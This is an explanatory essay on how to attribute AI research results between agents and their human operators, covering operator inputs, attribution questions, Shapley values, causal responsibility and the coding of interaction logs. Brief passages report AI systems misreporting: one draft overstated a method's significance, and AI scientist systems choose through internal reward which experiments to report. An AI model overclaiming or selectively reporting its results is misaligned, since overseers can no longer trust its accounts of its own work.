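# How to tell how much of a research result an AI produced and how much its human users did

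## What counts as human input to an AI-produced research result

AI systems now write proofs, run experiments and draft papers, usually with people involved at several points. Attribution is a judgement of how much of a result is due to the AI and how much to those people. The question comes up more often as AI output grows. According to *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026), OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts in one public repository in October 2026, more than human referees could read in a reasonable time.

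Human input is anything people supply to the work, including the question, instructions, tools, hints, corrections, checks, selection and lab work. The definition has to be this broad because the inputs people forget to mention, such as the test that determines what counts as an improvement, can shape a result more than any message they typed to the AI.

### The research agent and its operator

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces a continuation of whatever text it receives. On its own, it produces one response and stops. A research agent is a language model running in a loop. The model writes a plan and a command, such as code to run. Ordinary software executes the command and returns the output, which the model uses to choose the next step. The loop ends when the model outputs a message that the task is finished or the agent reaches a limit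 on time or money.

In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) count a system as an agent if it picks the next action within at least one stage of the research, but not if a person drives every step with separate prompts.

The operator is the person or team who sets the agent to work. Operators write the task, give the agent data and computers, set the limits and take the result at the end. Some approve every step, while others leave the agent to run overnight. An example of the second kind is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in March 2026. According to TechnTrek (2026), the project has three files. The person writes a page of instructions in the first, and the agent may rewrite the training program in the second. The agent can't change the third, which prepares the data, or the scoring. Each experiment trains a small language model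 for five minutes, after which the agent keeps or discards its change. According to the website Garry's List, the agent runs about 100 experiments a night.

The operator edits no code overnight, but has already decided what "better" means, which data to use and how long each experiment lasts. Because each experiment lasts less than an hour, a training method that needs an hour to show its benefit can't win, however good it is.

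The text that the model learned from is also human input, because people wrote it. Most accounts leave it out, much as mathematicians don't list their schoolteachers as co-authors. That seems reasonable unless the text contained the answer, which is a separate problem.

### Human input from the question to the paper

Most projects begin with a person's choice of topic. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, notes that people give a predictive system its problem, training data and measure of success. Even Adam, a robot that King's group built to choose and run its own yeast experiments, could select only among growth tests that people had specified and could not invent another kind of test.

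Human input at this stage can be tiny. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) ran The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI that goes from idea to finished paper, and aimed it at a conference workshop simply by prompting it with the workshop's theme. The theme still mattered, since it was where deep learning falls short, and the one AI-generated paper that scored above the acceptance threshold reported a negative result.

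People can contribute at the design stage by setting the rules. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) used a later Sakana system to extend Error Diffusion, a way of training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method of sending error signals backwards through the network. The researchers chose the topic, the benchmarks and the first rubrics, which are written conditions that a valid solution must meet. One rubric forbade backpropagation in disguise, and a high score that broke this rule did not count as progress. Within those rules, the system came up with the mechanism that let the method sort inputs into more than two classes. The researchers then carried the best version over to reinforcement learning, where a system learns from trial and reward. They prepared the test environments and added another rule, and the system adapted the method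 again. The AI came up with the inventive steps, but people set the rules that made those steps interesting, so there is no obvious way to separate the two contributions.

Starting material is a form of human input that is easy to overlook. For a case study in which the same system worked autonomously, Lange and colleagues supplied the source text and code of a published paper to improve on. They also fixed the data and scoring scripts, and limited training to three hours on one processor. These inputs did not determine the outcome, though. The researchers tried three pairings of a model with coding software, for 40 steps each. Two reached near-perfect scores, and the third stayed below 50%.

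People also build the software around the model, though accounts of the research tend to leave this work out. The contributions list for The AI Scientist includes the people who coded the search procedure, the idea generator and the automatic reviewer, and one who "tailored the paper generation pipeline to the workshop". How much such work matters is somewhat unclear. Across five research tasks, Lange and colleagues found that swapping the coding software made only minor differences and that the choice of model mattered more. However, they also concluded from their ablations (removing one ingredient and rerunning the work) that the layer coordinating several agents affects reliability.

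Somebody decides when the agent stops. In The AI Scientist each experiment could last an hour at most, and the final two experimental stages ended when the computing budget ran out. The budget is a human contribution because Yamada and colleagues found that an automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers produced with more computing. Steering is human input during the work that changes what the AI does next. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of the field, lists what people still decide in systems where the AI does much of the labour, including whether a line of work should continue and whether its outputs are valid. Research with physical equipment adds manual work. King describes technicians who load plates, replace pipette tips and clear faults around a liquid-handling robot.

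People and AI agents can share the analysis behind a result. In *AI Agents as a Research Team* (2026), a case study in stellar spectroscopy, people supplied the problem, a database of synthetic spectra and their earlier notebooks. The agents noticed that the predicted response to magnesium in cool stars did not rise or fall steadily, and an agent assigned to act as critic challenged the interpretation. The people then decided to keep the awkward finding in the paper and explain what further comparison it needed.

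Checking a result often requires a decision that no program can make. Eigner and colleagues ran three mathematical tools on the claim that the largest value of x·e^(−x), for x from zero upwards, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, about 0.3679, so the claim is false if the author meant exactly 0.37 and true if the author meant a rounded figure. Two of the tools refuted the first reading and confirmed the second, but only the author knows which one was meant. Using AI reviewers instead of human experts can also change the verdict. *Agon* (2026) cites a comparison on the same manuscripts in which AI reviewers gave an average score of 7.73 and human experts 6.01, though it covered only three case studies and six experts.

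Human edits to an AI's draft are easy to count in words, but word counts don't show how much the edits changed the paper's claims. Before submitting the Error Diffusion paper, Lange and colleagues inserted 664 words, or 17.5% of the system's draft, and deleted 405, or 10.7%. The draft said the new method significantly exceeded the standard one, but after adding proper statistics, the researchers changed a handful of words to say that it performed on par. They also checked every reference by hand and removed several that did not support the text.

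The last input, and perhaps the one readers hear least about, is selection, which means people choosing which problems, attempts or outputs to pursue or show. Yamada and colleagues filtered the most promising outputs of The AI Scientist at each stage and submitted three manuscripts, one of which passed. They argue that the filtering affected only the cost, since the system would have produced the same three papers anyway, along with others. That is a fair point about the text of the papers, which nobody edited, but it is less convincing about the system, because someone who has to read through many papers to find a good one has done some of the work. Ding and colleagues found disclosures of how results were chosen for 16 of the 24 systems they examined, although a second coder agreed with the first on that question only 60% of the time. According to *The More You Automate, the Less You See*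 (2025), AI scientist systems also select which experiments to report, through an internal reward, and this biases the results before any person sees them.

### One project, two true accounts

Take an invented project. Two researchers at an AI company want to train a small language model to the same test score with less computing. They set an agent on the problem, and its 40th attempt succeeds, with a fifth less computing than the standard method. (An attempt is one run of an AI system on a problem, whether or not anyone reports it.) Along the way the researchers send three hints:

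- After attempt 9 they tell the agent to stop adjusting the learning rate, which sets how big a step the model takes at each update, and to look at the order in which the model sees its training data.
- After attempt 21 they point out a bug in its code.
- After attempt 34 they suggest combining two earlier ideas that had each nearly worked.

They then spend two days checking the result.

| Stage | The researchers | The agent |
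|---|---|---|
| Question | Chose the goal | Nothing |
| Design | Wrote the scoring test and the rules, set the computing budget | Proposed a method for each attempt |
| Building | Supplied the agent software and a working training program | Wrote the code for all 40 methods |
| Running | Sent three hints, decided to stop after attempt 40 | Ran all the training |
| Analysis | Read short summaries | Compared the scores and wrote the summaries |
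| Checking | Spent two days rerunning the winning method and reading its code | Answered questions about the code |
| Writing up | Chose to report attempt 40, edited the draft | Wrote the draft |

The company's press office and its researchers could credit this result differently without either saying anything false. The press office could announce that an AI had discovered a better training method, because the agent proposed every method, wrote all the new code and ran every experiment, while the people typed three short messages. The researchers could tell a conference that they had discovered the method using AI, because they picked the problem, defined success, turned the search towards data order, supplied the combination that worked, and established that the gain was real after 39 attempts that fell short.

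They differ on how much each input counts, especially the third hint. That hint saved a few hours if the agent would have tried the combination by itself at attempt 45, but it may be the discovery if the agent would never have tried it. Anyone with the interaction log, the stored record of prompts, replies and actions, can look up who suggested what, but not what would have happened without the hint.

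Eigner and colleagues refuse to give an overall "AI share" because a conceptual correction, thousands of lines of code and a final acceptance have no common unit. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which deals with research in information theory, recommends describing the main components instead, and notes that a largely AI-generated argument can depend on one crucial human correction. The reverse also happens, when AI supplies the one lemma missing from a human proof. For the invented project, describing the main components would mean naming the data-order idea, the combination and the check, and saying where each came from.

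Yamada and colleagues call their workshop paper "fully AI-generated", while Lange and colleagues, from the same company, insist that human researchers produced the Error Diffusion paper using their system as a tool. Both labels are defensible, since people edited and redirected the second project and left the text of the first unchanged. But the "fully AI-generated" label does not show that people picked the first paper from a larger batch.

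### Why the answer matters

Scientific credit is the most familiar reason to ask what counts as human input. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for developing AlphaFold, though the program itself made the predictions of protein shapes. With general-purpose agents, the builders, the operators and the people who check the output may be three separate groups, and it is less clear who should get the equivalent credit. Credit also comes with blame. In Northeastern Global News' *Who gets credit when AI joins the team?*, the computer scientist Saiph Savage asks who is responsible when a researcher accepts an AI-generated hypothesis because it sounds convincing and it turns out to be wrong. Her colleagues use the term "contribution dissolution" for the way an AI can shift credit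 for key ideas when it tidies a group's notes.

AI companies have a commercial interest in crediting a discovery to their system rather than to staff who used it. Undark reports that conference reviewers accepted three of four papers by Carl, an AI system from the company Autoscience Institute. Carl wrote them "with varying levels of human input", a phrase that could cover almost anything in the table above. Figures can be just as vague. In *Atria Dawn* (2026), an AI developer's account of work on its own system, 713 of 739 research tasks (96.5%) involved AI. A task where somebody asked the AI one question counts the same as a task the AI did alone, and the work that staff typically handed over included reporting on the state of a run and running a train-and-evaluate cycle on a dataset they had specified. Judging how much of a whole organisation's research is automated requires a finer scale.

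The third reason concerns proposals to pause AI development once AI can do AI research by itself. The invented project is a small piece of AI research, and its result could be used to train the next agent. As long as each such step needs human hints and a two-day check, people's working hours limit the speed of the whole process. The proposals are meant to catch the situation where the hints and checks become unnecessary and that limit disappears. An observer will notice this change too late if they wrongly treat the three hints as essential, or call for a pause too early if they overlook hints that were essential.

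Developers' descriptions of their systems make human input hard to judge. *Agon* notes that most developers describe the human as a supervisor or collaborator, but few define where the system needs human judgement and where it only allows it. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that successes such as AlphaFold relied on human judgement and therefore don't show that full autonomy is close. It also discusses the opposite worry, that human oversight could become so nominal that "co-scientist" is just a label for a workflow that already runs by itself.

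## Choosing which attribution question to ask

The press office and the researchers in the invented project disagree partly because the press office is asking who wrote the code and ran the experiments, while the researchers are asking what would have happened without their involvement. "How much did the AI do?" can mean either of these questions, or at least three others.

### Five questions in one

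| Question | What answers it | In the invented project |
|---|---|---|
| Could the AI have done it without the people? | Rerunning the research with the human input removed | Running the agent again with no hints |
| Could the people have done it without the AI? | Giving comparable people the same problem and no AI | Asking two similar researchers to find the saving themselves |
| How much did each add? | Success rates for the people alone, the AI alone and both together | Repeating the project several times in each arrangement |
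| Who made the decisions? | Reading the interaction log | Tracing the data-order idea and the winning combination to their origin |
| How much faster did the work go? | Timing similar work with and without AI, with chance deciding which tasks get it | Comparing total working time, including the two days of checking |

Different attribution questions can have opposite answers for the same result. An AI might be able to produce a result unaided, while the people make every decision because they prefer to stay involved. Or a team might have needed a year without the AI and a month with it, so the AI wasn't necessary for the result but saved eleven months.

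A real example comes from *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026), a case study of a physicist who supervised an AI agent as it wrote scientific software. The physicist accounted for only a small fraction of the session time but made all the decisive judgements, including the decisions to redesign the software's architecture and to reject a patch to its calibration. The paper concludes that credit should reflect "irreplaceability, not volume". I think this principle is sensible, but as with the third hint in the invented project, nobody can tell from a log whether the agent would have failed without the physicist.

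King's proposed test for giving an AI system substantive credit combines two of the questions. The system must have produced the essential hypothesis, the decisive experiment or proof, and the central interpretation. The discovery must also have been unlikely without the system's contribution. An AI that made every important decision on a problem its operators could have solved themselves would pass the first part but fail the second.

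Even "who decided?" can have different answers for the goals and the detailed requirements. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, traced where the goals came from in 638 logs of people working with AI models. The models accounted for 11–26% of the contributions that shaped the goals, but for substantially more of the detailed requirements.

Which question matters depends on what the answer is for. Someone assigning credit for a paper mostly wants to know who made the decisions, while someone worried about AI research running by itself wants to know what the AI could do without people, and how fast. A team deciding which AI to use needs to know what each one would add to the team's own abilities. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) formally separates the value of an AI's information by itself from the value it adds to what a particular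 person already knows. A team could therefore gain more from the weaker of two systems if that system is good at things the team is not.

### Why the share of output answers none of them

Companies often report AI's contribution as a share of output. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* that its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase as of May. Fortune (2026) gave this figure just after a warning that AI might soon improve itself without meaningful human involvement, so a reader could easily take the figure as a measure of how close AI is to doing that.

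The 80% is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company considers it conservative because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from automatic tools rather than people. Its leaders have also estimated 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code. So the share depends on which code is counted.

A line count measures who wrote the lines. It would be the same 80% whether engineers specified every function and Claude filled them in, or Claude planned the work and engineers added the last fifth. We also can't tell from it whether Claude could have done the work without the engineers, who set the goals and directed and reviewed much of the work.

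The 80% figure also doesn't show what the engineers could have done without Claude. Claude's share was in the low single digits before February 2025, so they could presumably have written much of the 80% themselves. Other parts would probably never have been written. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of errors, and the engineer overseeing it estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. The figure counts a routine line that saved somebody a minute of typing the same as a line from one of those fixes.

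The share of the work an AI did doesn't measure how much it sped the work up. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. When the company polled 130 research staff in March 2026, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

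The same post contains more direct evidence of what AI can do without people. Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in around a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, while the agents designed every experiment. The comparison is uneven because the agents had far more hours, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Still, the test measured the result with people removed from part of the process, which counting lines cannot do.

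*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) proposes calculating the human share of a text from its surprisal, a measure of how improbable a language model finds it. If a text has a surprisal of 100 units on its own and 40 once the model has seen the person's prompt, the prompt accounts for 60 of the 100 units, so the text scores as 60% human. The score fell in the expected order as people supplied less, from a full draft down to just a subject. It also agreed with human judges on 97.4% of 1,000 pairs of texts, though the researchers had picked only pairs with clearly different scores.

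*Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (Amin, Lu and Yin, 2026) shows that random codes in a prompt can inflate this measure. The researchers asked models to write news articles from a title and to copy eight random codes from the prompt into the text. Adding the codes raised the human score by 20 points in one test, more than the 17 points gained by supplying a summary of the article instead of just a title. Random codes are nearly impossible to predict without the prompt and nearly certain with it, so they raise the score a lot even though they add nothing to the article. With one model, the same articles averaged 85% human when the evaluator saw the full prompt and 15% when it saw the prompt without the codes.

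They also point out that a transcript doesn't show whether a person wrote the prompt or pasted it from another AI, a problem that no better formula would fix. If an AI could have written the prompt, any method that relies on the transcript alone will, in the worst case, be off by at least half of the contribution in question.

### Two parties who need each other

Measuring what each party added requires comparing success rates, the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose a team and its AI system tackle many problems of similar difficulty. "The AI alone" means that someone gives it the question and then leaves it to work, and "the people alone" means the same team without the AI. The rates below are invented. Measuring real ones takes repeated runs in each arrangement, which is expensive.

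| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without the people | 0% | 20% |
| With the people | 10% | 80% |

The success rate falls from 80% to 20% without the people, and to 10% without the AI. An AI company could therefore claim that its system accounts for 70 of the 80 points, and the people could claim 60. Both calculations are correct, but they add up to 130 points, more than the 80 the team achieved.

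The excess comes from counting the same 50 points twice. The people alone get 10 points and the AI alone gets 20, which makes 30. The other 50, called the interaction, appear only when the two work together, perhaps because the people notice when the AI is stuck and the AI tries more ideas than they have time for. Removing either party loses all 50, so the 60 is 10 + 50 and the 70 is 20 + 50.

Measuring what each party adds on its own has the opposite fault, because it can assign too little credit. If the people alone add 10 points, the AI alone adds 20, and together they add 80, nobody gets credit for the remaining 50. The gap arises because each party's contribution depends on whether the other is also working.

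### Dividing the total with the Shapley value

The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, gets round this by averaging. Each party's share is the value it adds when it joins, averaged over every order in which the parties could join. With two parties there are only two orders:

- If the people join first, they add 10 points, and the AI then adds 70.
- If the AI joins first, it adds 20 points, and the people then add 60.

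The people's share is the average of 10 and 60, which is 35. The AI's share is the average of 20 and 70, which is 45. The two shares add up to 80, as they should. Equivalently, each party gets its solo rate plus half of the interaction, which is 10 + 25 for the people and 20 + 25 for the AI.

For n parties, where v(S) is the value that a group S achieves by itself, the share of party i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

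with the sum running over every group S that leaves out i. The second bracket is what i adds to the group. The first is the fraction of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, as *Compositional RL* (2026), a paper on training language models to work together, explains in its derivation.

The main argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that meets four conditions. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) sets them out. The shares must add up to the total. Two parties who would add the same amount to any team must get the same share. A party that never adds anything must get nothing. If the same parties play two games, each party's share in the combined game must be the sum of its shares in the two.

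These harmless-sounding conditions imply that two parties always split the interaction equally. Someone who thinks that the third hint in the invented project was the real discovery, and that the agent's coding was routine, has no particular reason to accept an equal split. The success rates neither support nor contradict that person's view.

The split also hides quite a lot. Here are three teams that all succeed 80% of the time:

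| | People alone | AI alone | Together | People's share | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 0% | 10% | 80% | 35 | 45 |
| Team B (the example above) | 10% | 20% | 80% | 35 | 45 |
| Team C | 35% | 45% | 80% | 35 | 45 |

In Team C the two parties' contributions add up, and the AI succeeds alone nearly half the time. In Team A it succeeds alone one time in ten. That difference is the most important one in the table for anyone asking whether AI research can run without people. But the Shapley value is identical in all three cases, because with two parties it depends only on the joint success rate and the gap between the solo rates.

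The split also depends on who counts as a party. Suppose that the people in Team B are two specialists, one who gives hints and one who checks results, and that neither is any use without the other. The AI still succeeds 20% of the time alone or with just one of them, and the two of them still succeed 10% of the time without it. The AI is equally likely to join first, second or third, and it adds 20, 20 or 70 points respectively. Its average is now 36.7 points, and the two people get 43.3 between them. The AI gets more credit than the people if they count as one party and less if they count as two, although the research is the same.

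Recent applications of the Shapley value mostly deal with AI models or with what goes into their output. *Compositional RL* uses it to measure how useful a language model is to groups of other models. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests a related method on three AI agents that each solve a separate part of a medical task. The parts don't interact, by design, so the difficulty in the example above can't arise. Applications to a person steering an AI through a research project are harder to find, probably because the success rates are missing. Measuring them would require the researcher to attempt the same problem repeatedly from scratch, as a model can, which isn't possible after seeing the answer.

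*AME* (2026), which divides the value of AI-generated images among contributors such as training images and the base model, reports another problem. Weak contributors get undeserved credit for what they would have added to small groups, so the paper introduces a penalty to counter this. The same thing can happen with people and AI. If the AI alone succeeds 80% of the time, the people alone 30%, and both together 80%, the people add nothing to the team's success rate. The Shapley value still credits them with 15 percentage points, because they would have succeeded 30% of the time without the AI.

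### When either party would have got there anyway

Suppose that the people and the AI would each certainly have solved the problem alone. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Removing either one would not change the result, so a test based on removal gives both zero credit, even though the problem was solved. Under King's second condition, the AI would also get no credit, because the people would have succeeded anyway, and the people would get none if the same condition were applied to them.

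In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2004) offer a way to handle such cases. They describe a situation using variables and equations that fix how each variable depends on the others, so one can change a variable and work out what follows. Roughly, an event counts as a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some change to the other facts. Its degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes needed to make the outcome depend on it.

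The standard example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters has a degree of responsibility of 1, because any of them could have changed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each supporter's degree is 1/6. By the same reasoning, if a team and an AI independently prove the same theorem, each has a degree of 1/2. If neither could have proved it alone, each has a degree of 1.

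The degree of responsibility measures how close a contribution came to being decisive, which is arguably what people want to know about a hint. The degrees aren't shares, so they don't have to add up to a fixed total. In the 11–0 election they sum to 11/6, whereas the Shapley value would give each voter 1/11 of the victory. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out that the degree of responsibility lies between 0 and 1 but doesn't behave like a probability.

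It also matters who gets there first. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock hits first. Billy's throw would have broken the bottle, but it didn't, so his degree of responsibility is 0. Likewise, an AI that completes a proof on Monday is a cause of the result even if a rival group was going to finish on Friday. Suzy's degree is 1/2, because one change (Billy not throwing) makes her throw decisive. However, it rises to 1 in a more detailed model that allows for Billy throwing and missing. Chockler and Halpern suspect that this possibility is unreasonable given his perfect aim, but it shows that the number depends on modelling choices that somebody has to defend.

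The method gives the third hint in the invented project a degree of responsibility of 1 if the agent would never have tried the combination, and 1/2 if it would have tried it at attempt 45. Nobody knows which is true. Chockler and Halpern handle uncertainty with a separate quantity, the degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what the person believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and nobody knows which one has the only rifle with live bullets. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. An observer could average the hint's two possible degrees in the same way. At even odds the result is 3/4, but this is only as good as the guess about the odds, and rerunning the agent without the hint would be a better way to estimate them.

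Small inputs can also matter collectively when none of them matters individually. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, consider 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish die out if at least ten of them overfish. Everyone overfishes, expecting the others to do the same, and no individual makes a noticeable difference. They therefore assess the group's blame first, according to how easily the group could have coordinated, and then use the Shapley value to divide it among the members. The same could be true of dozens of minor corrections in a research log. An agent might cope without any one of them but fail if all were missing, so someone who removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that the human input contributed nothing.

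None of this settles who should answer for a mistake. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) note that causal responsibility doesn't automatically imply blame or legal responsibility. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object to using the Shapley value for blame because it can penalise whoever contributed most to the task. They instead ask whether people working alone would have made the same error. Even if they would have, the paper holds the AI and the designers of its warning system responsible when the AI failed to ask for human help, which is a judgement about how the AI ought to have behaved. Similarly, *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that records of AI involvement can't establish whether a contribution was legitimate or should reduce someone's professional credit.

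### Whether to split at all

*From Formulation to Articulation* rejects percentage splits partly because contributions have no common unit, so time spent, amount of text and number of proof steps can all give different figures. The deeper objection is that contributions depend on each other. A person's reduction of the problem may make an AI's lemma possible, and that lemma may make the rest of the person's proof possible. Dividing the proof into a human fraction and an AI fraction is then a bit like dividing a rectangle's area into a part due to its width and a part due to its height.

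*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives an example of how complete this dependence can be. A disease affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. Because the disease is so rare, a patient assessed and flagged by only one of them has just a 6.5% chance of having it. If both flag the same patient and their errors are independent, the chance rises to about 83%. If treatment requires a better than 50% chance of disease, neither the doctor's nor the AI's assessment alone would ever lead to treatment, but together they catch about half of all cases. The Shapley value splits the benefit equally, but only because the two are interchangeable in the calculation.

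I find this objection convincing against the split, but it doesn't affect the success rates used to calculate the split. For Team B, the AI succeeds 20% of the time without the people, the people succeed 10% of the time without the AI, and both together succeed 80% of the time. Each rate is a prediction that someone could check, and none depends on how we choose to divide the interaction. The fourth rate, for neither party, is zero here, but it would be higher if the starting program already met the target in some cases, and neither party should get credit for those. Anyone who has all four rates can calculate the Shapley value or any other split they prefer, but the rates can't be recovered from "35 and 45" alone.

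The rates apply to a particular team using a particular AI system on a particular kind of problem, and a stronger model or a more experienced team would change them. They are also averages, so they are weak evidence about a one-off result such as the proof of a famous conjecture, where there may be no comparable problems to try and the people involved already know the answer. The interaction log may then be the best evidence left, but it shows who made the decisions rather than whose contribution was needed.

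## Reading the interaction log for who decided and who executed

The log of an AI research project can run to thousands of lines, and most of them record no decision at all. Anyone who wants to know who made the decisions has to pull them out first. A workable procedure has four steps:

1. Keep the full log, with times, including failed sessions and restarts. A summary that the AI wrote afterwards is no substitute, because the AI chose what to put in it.
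2. Split the log into decisions. A decision is a point where the work could reasonably have gone another way, such as which method to try next or when to stop.
3. Mark who proposed each decision, who chose it, who carried it out and who corrected it, if anyone did.
4. Count the marks separately for each research stage, from the question to the write-up.

Proposing and choosing get separate marks because an agent often offers several options and a person picks one. It also helps to have two people mark the same sample and compare their marks. Ding and colleagues' two coders often disagreed about what a published paper disclosed, and a log is probably more open to interpretation than a paper.

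Here are ten decisions from the invented project. A real log of 40 attempts would contain hundreds.

| | Stage | Decision | Proposed | Chose | Carried out | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question | Aim for the same test score with less computing | Researchers | Researchers | – | – |
| 2 | Design | Fix the scoring test and the rules | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers | – |
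| 3 | Design | Start by adjusting the learning rate | Agent | Agent | Agent | Researchers |
| 4 | Design | Look at the order of the training data | Researchers | Researchers | Agent | – |
| 5 | Design | Show the model short texts first | Agent | Agent | Agent | – |
| 6 | Design | Combine two earlier ideas | Researchers | Researchers | Agent | – |
| 7 | Building | Rewrite the code that loads the data | Agent | Agent | Agent | Researchers |
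| 8 | Running | Stop after attempt 40 | Agent | Researchers | Agent | – |
| 9 | Checking | Accept the saving as real | Agent | Researchers | Researchers | – |
| 10 | Writing up | Report attempt 40 alone | Researchers | Researchers | Agent | – |

Each side proposed five of the ten decisions. The researchers chose seven and the agent carried out seven, so the totals can support giving either side most of the credit. The counts by stage are more informative. The researchers chose everything at the question, running, checking and writing-up stages, and three of the five design decisions. The agent's three choices were all in design and building, and the researchers later corrected two of them. If the next project's log shows the agent choosing all the design decisions, its total might rise only from three to six, which would understate the change.

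### One label for a whole conversation

Marking a table by hand works for a single project, but a company with millions of logs needs a quicker method. The simplest is to give each conversation one label. Anthropic does this in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Claude reads a sample of anonymised transcripts and answers set questions about each one, and the researchers see only the totals. Claude sorts each conversation into one of five types, which Anthropic groups into automation (the person hands the task over) and augmentation (the person and the AI work on it together).

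| Class | Type | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Directive | Hands over a task with little back-and-forth, such as translating a document |
| Automation | Feedback loop | Hands over a task and reacts to the result, such as asking for a more casual email |
| Augmentation | Task iteration | Works through the task together with Claude |
| Augmentation | Validation | Asks for feedback on their own work |
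| Augmentation | Learning | Asks for an explanation |

In *Economic primitives*, the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) classed 52% of November 2025 conversations on its consumer site, Claude.ai, as augmentation and 45% as automation. Augmentation had led by 56% to 41% in January 2025, but automation had overtaken it by August. The share of directive conversations rose from 27% to 39%, then fell to 32%. Anthropic suggests that new features such as file creation and memory may have led people to stay more involved. By February 2026 augmentation had reached 53%, according to the trade outlet PPC Land.

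Many businesses use Claude through an API, which lets their own software send it requests. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77% of this use followed automation patterns, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai. That is roughly the gap one would expect, since a program doesn't hold a conversation. The people who wrote the program decided what to ask and what to do with the answers, but the transcript doesn't include those decisions. So the 77% figure is better evidence of how requests arrive than of who planned the work.

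*Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports that automation fell sharply in the API data. PPC Land attributes this to how workflows are classified. Anthropic also notes that Claude Code, its coding agent, had grown to a large share of the API sample and splits each job into smaller requests that are labeled separately. Measured automation could therefore have fallen without people handing any less work to the AI.

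How much Claude decides for itself also depends on which Anthropic product people use. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) had a model rate this on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork (another Claude product), and about two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same tasks. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in chat and Cowork, but one prompt in Claude Code. The gap shrank but persisted when Anthropic compared sessions using the same model.

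These labels are useful for tracking habits across millions of people, but they are a poor guide to attribution. The log of the invented project contains one task and three hints spread over 40 attempts. A model would probably label this a feedback loop, which counts as automation, even though the researchers made seven of the ten decisions. If someone instead spent an hour with Claude polishing the wording of an argument that Claude came up with, that would count as augmentation.

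Sorting conversations by research stage has a similar limitation. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*, 2026), Anthropic sorted 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026 by task. Data analysis made up 33.7% of sessions in chat and Cowork and 48.1% in Claude Code, while generating ideas and hypotheses made up 4.2% and 2.1%. Researchers spend about 7.1% of their working time on ideas, so they seem to keep more of that stage to themselves. But these shares measure only how often people used Claude at each stage, and a single session might supply the idea for a year's work.

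### Planning decisions and execution decisions

Anthropic has also had a model do something close to the ten-decision table. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and sorted them into planning (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) and execution (such as which files to change and which commands to run). It then assigned each decision to the user or to Claude.

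On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Each prompt led to around ten actions by Claude, compared with about 16 in sessions where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions and about eight where the user made over 80% of the execution decisions.

A log with few human messages and a lot of AI work may come from a person who knew exactly what to ask for. In the study, a typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. The classifier rated expertise partly by how precisely people framed their directions and what they asked Claude to verify. Novices' sessions reached verified success, which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time. For people rated intermediate or above, the figure was 28–33%, even when Anthropic compared only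 sessions of similar kind and value.

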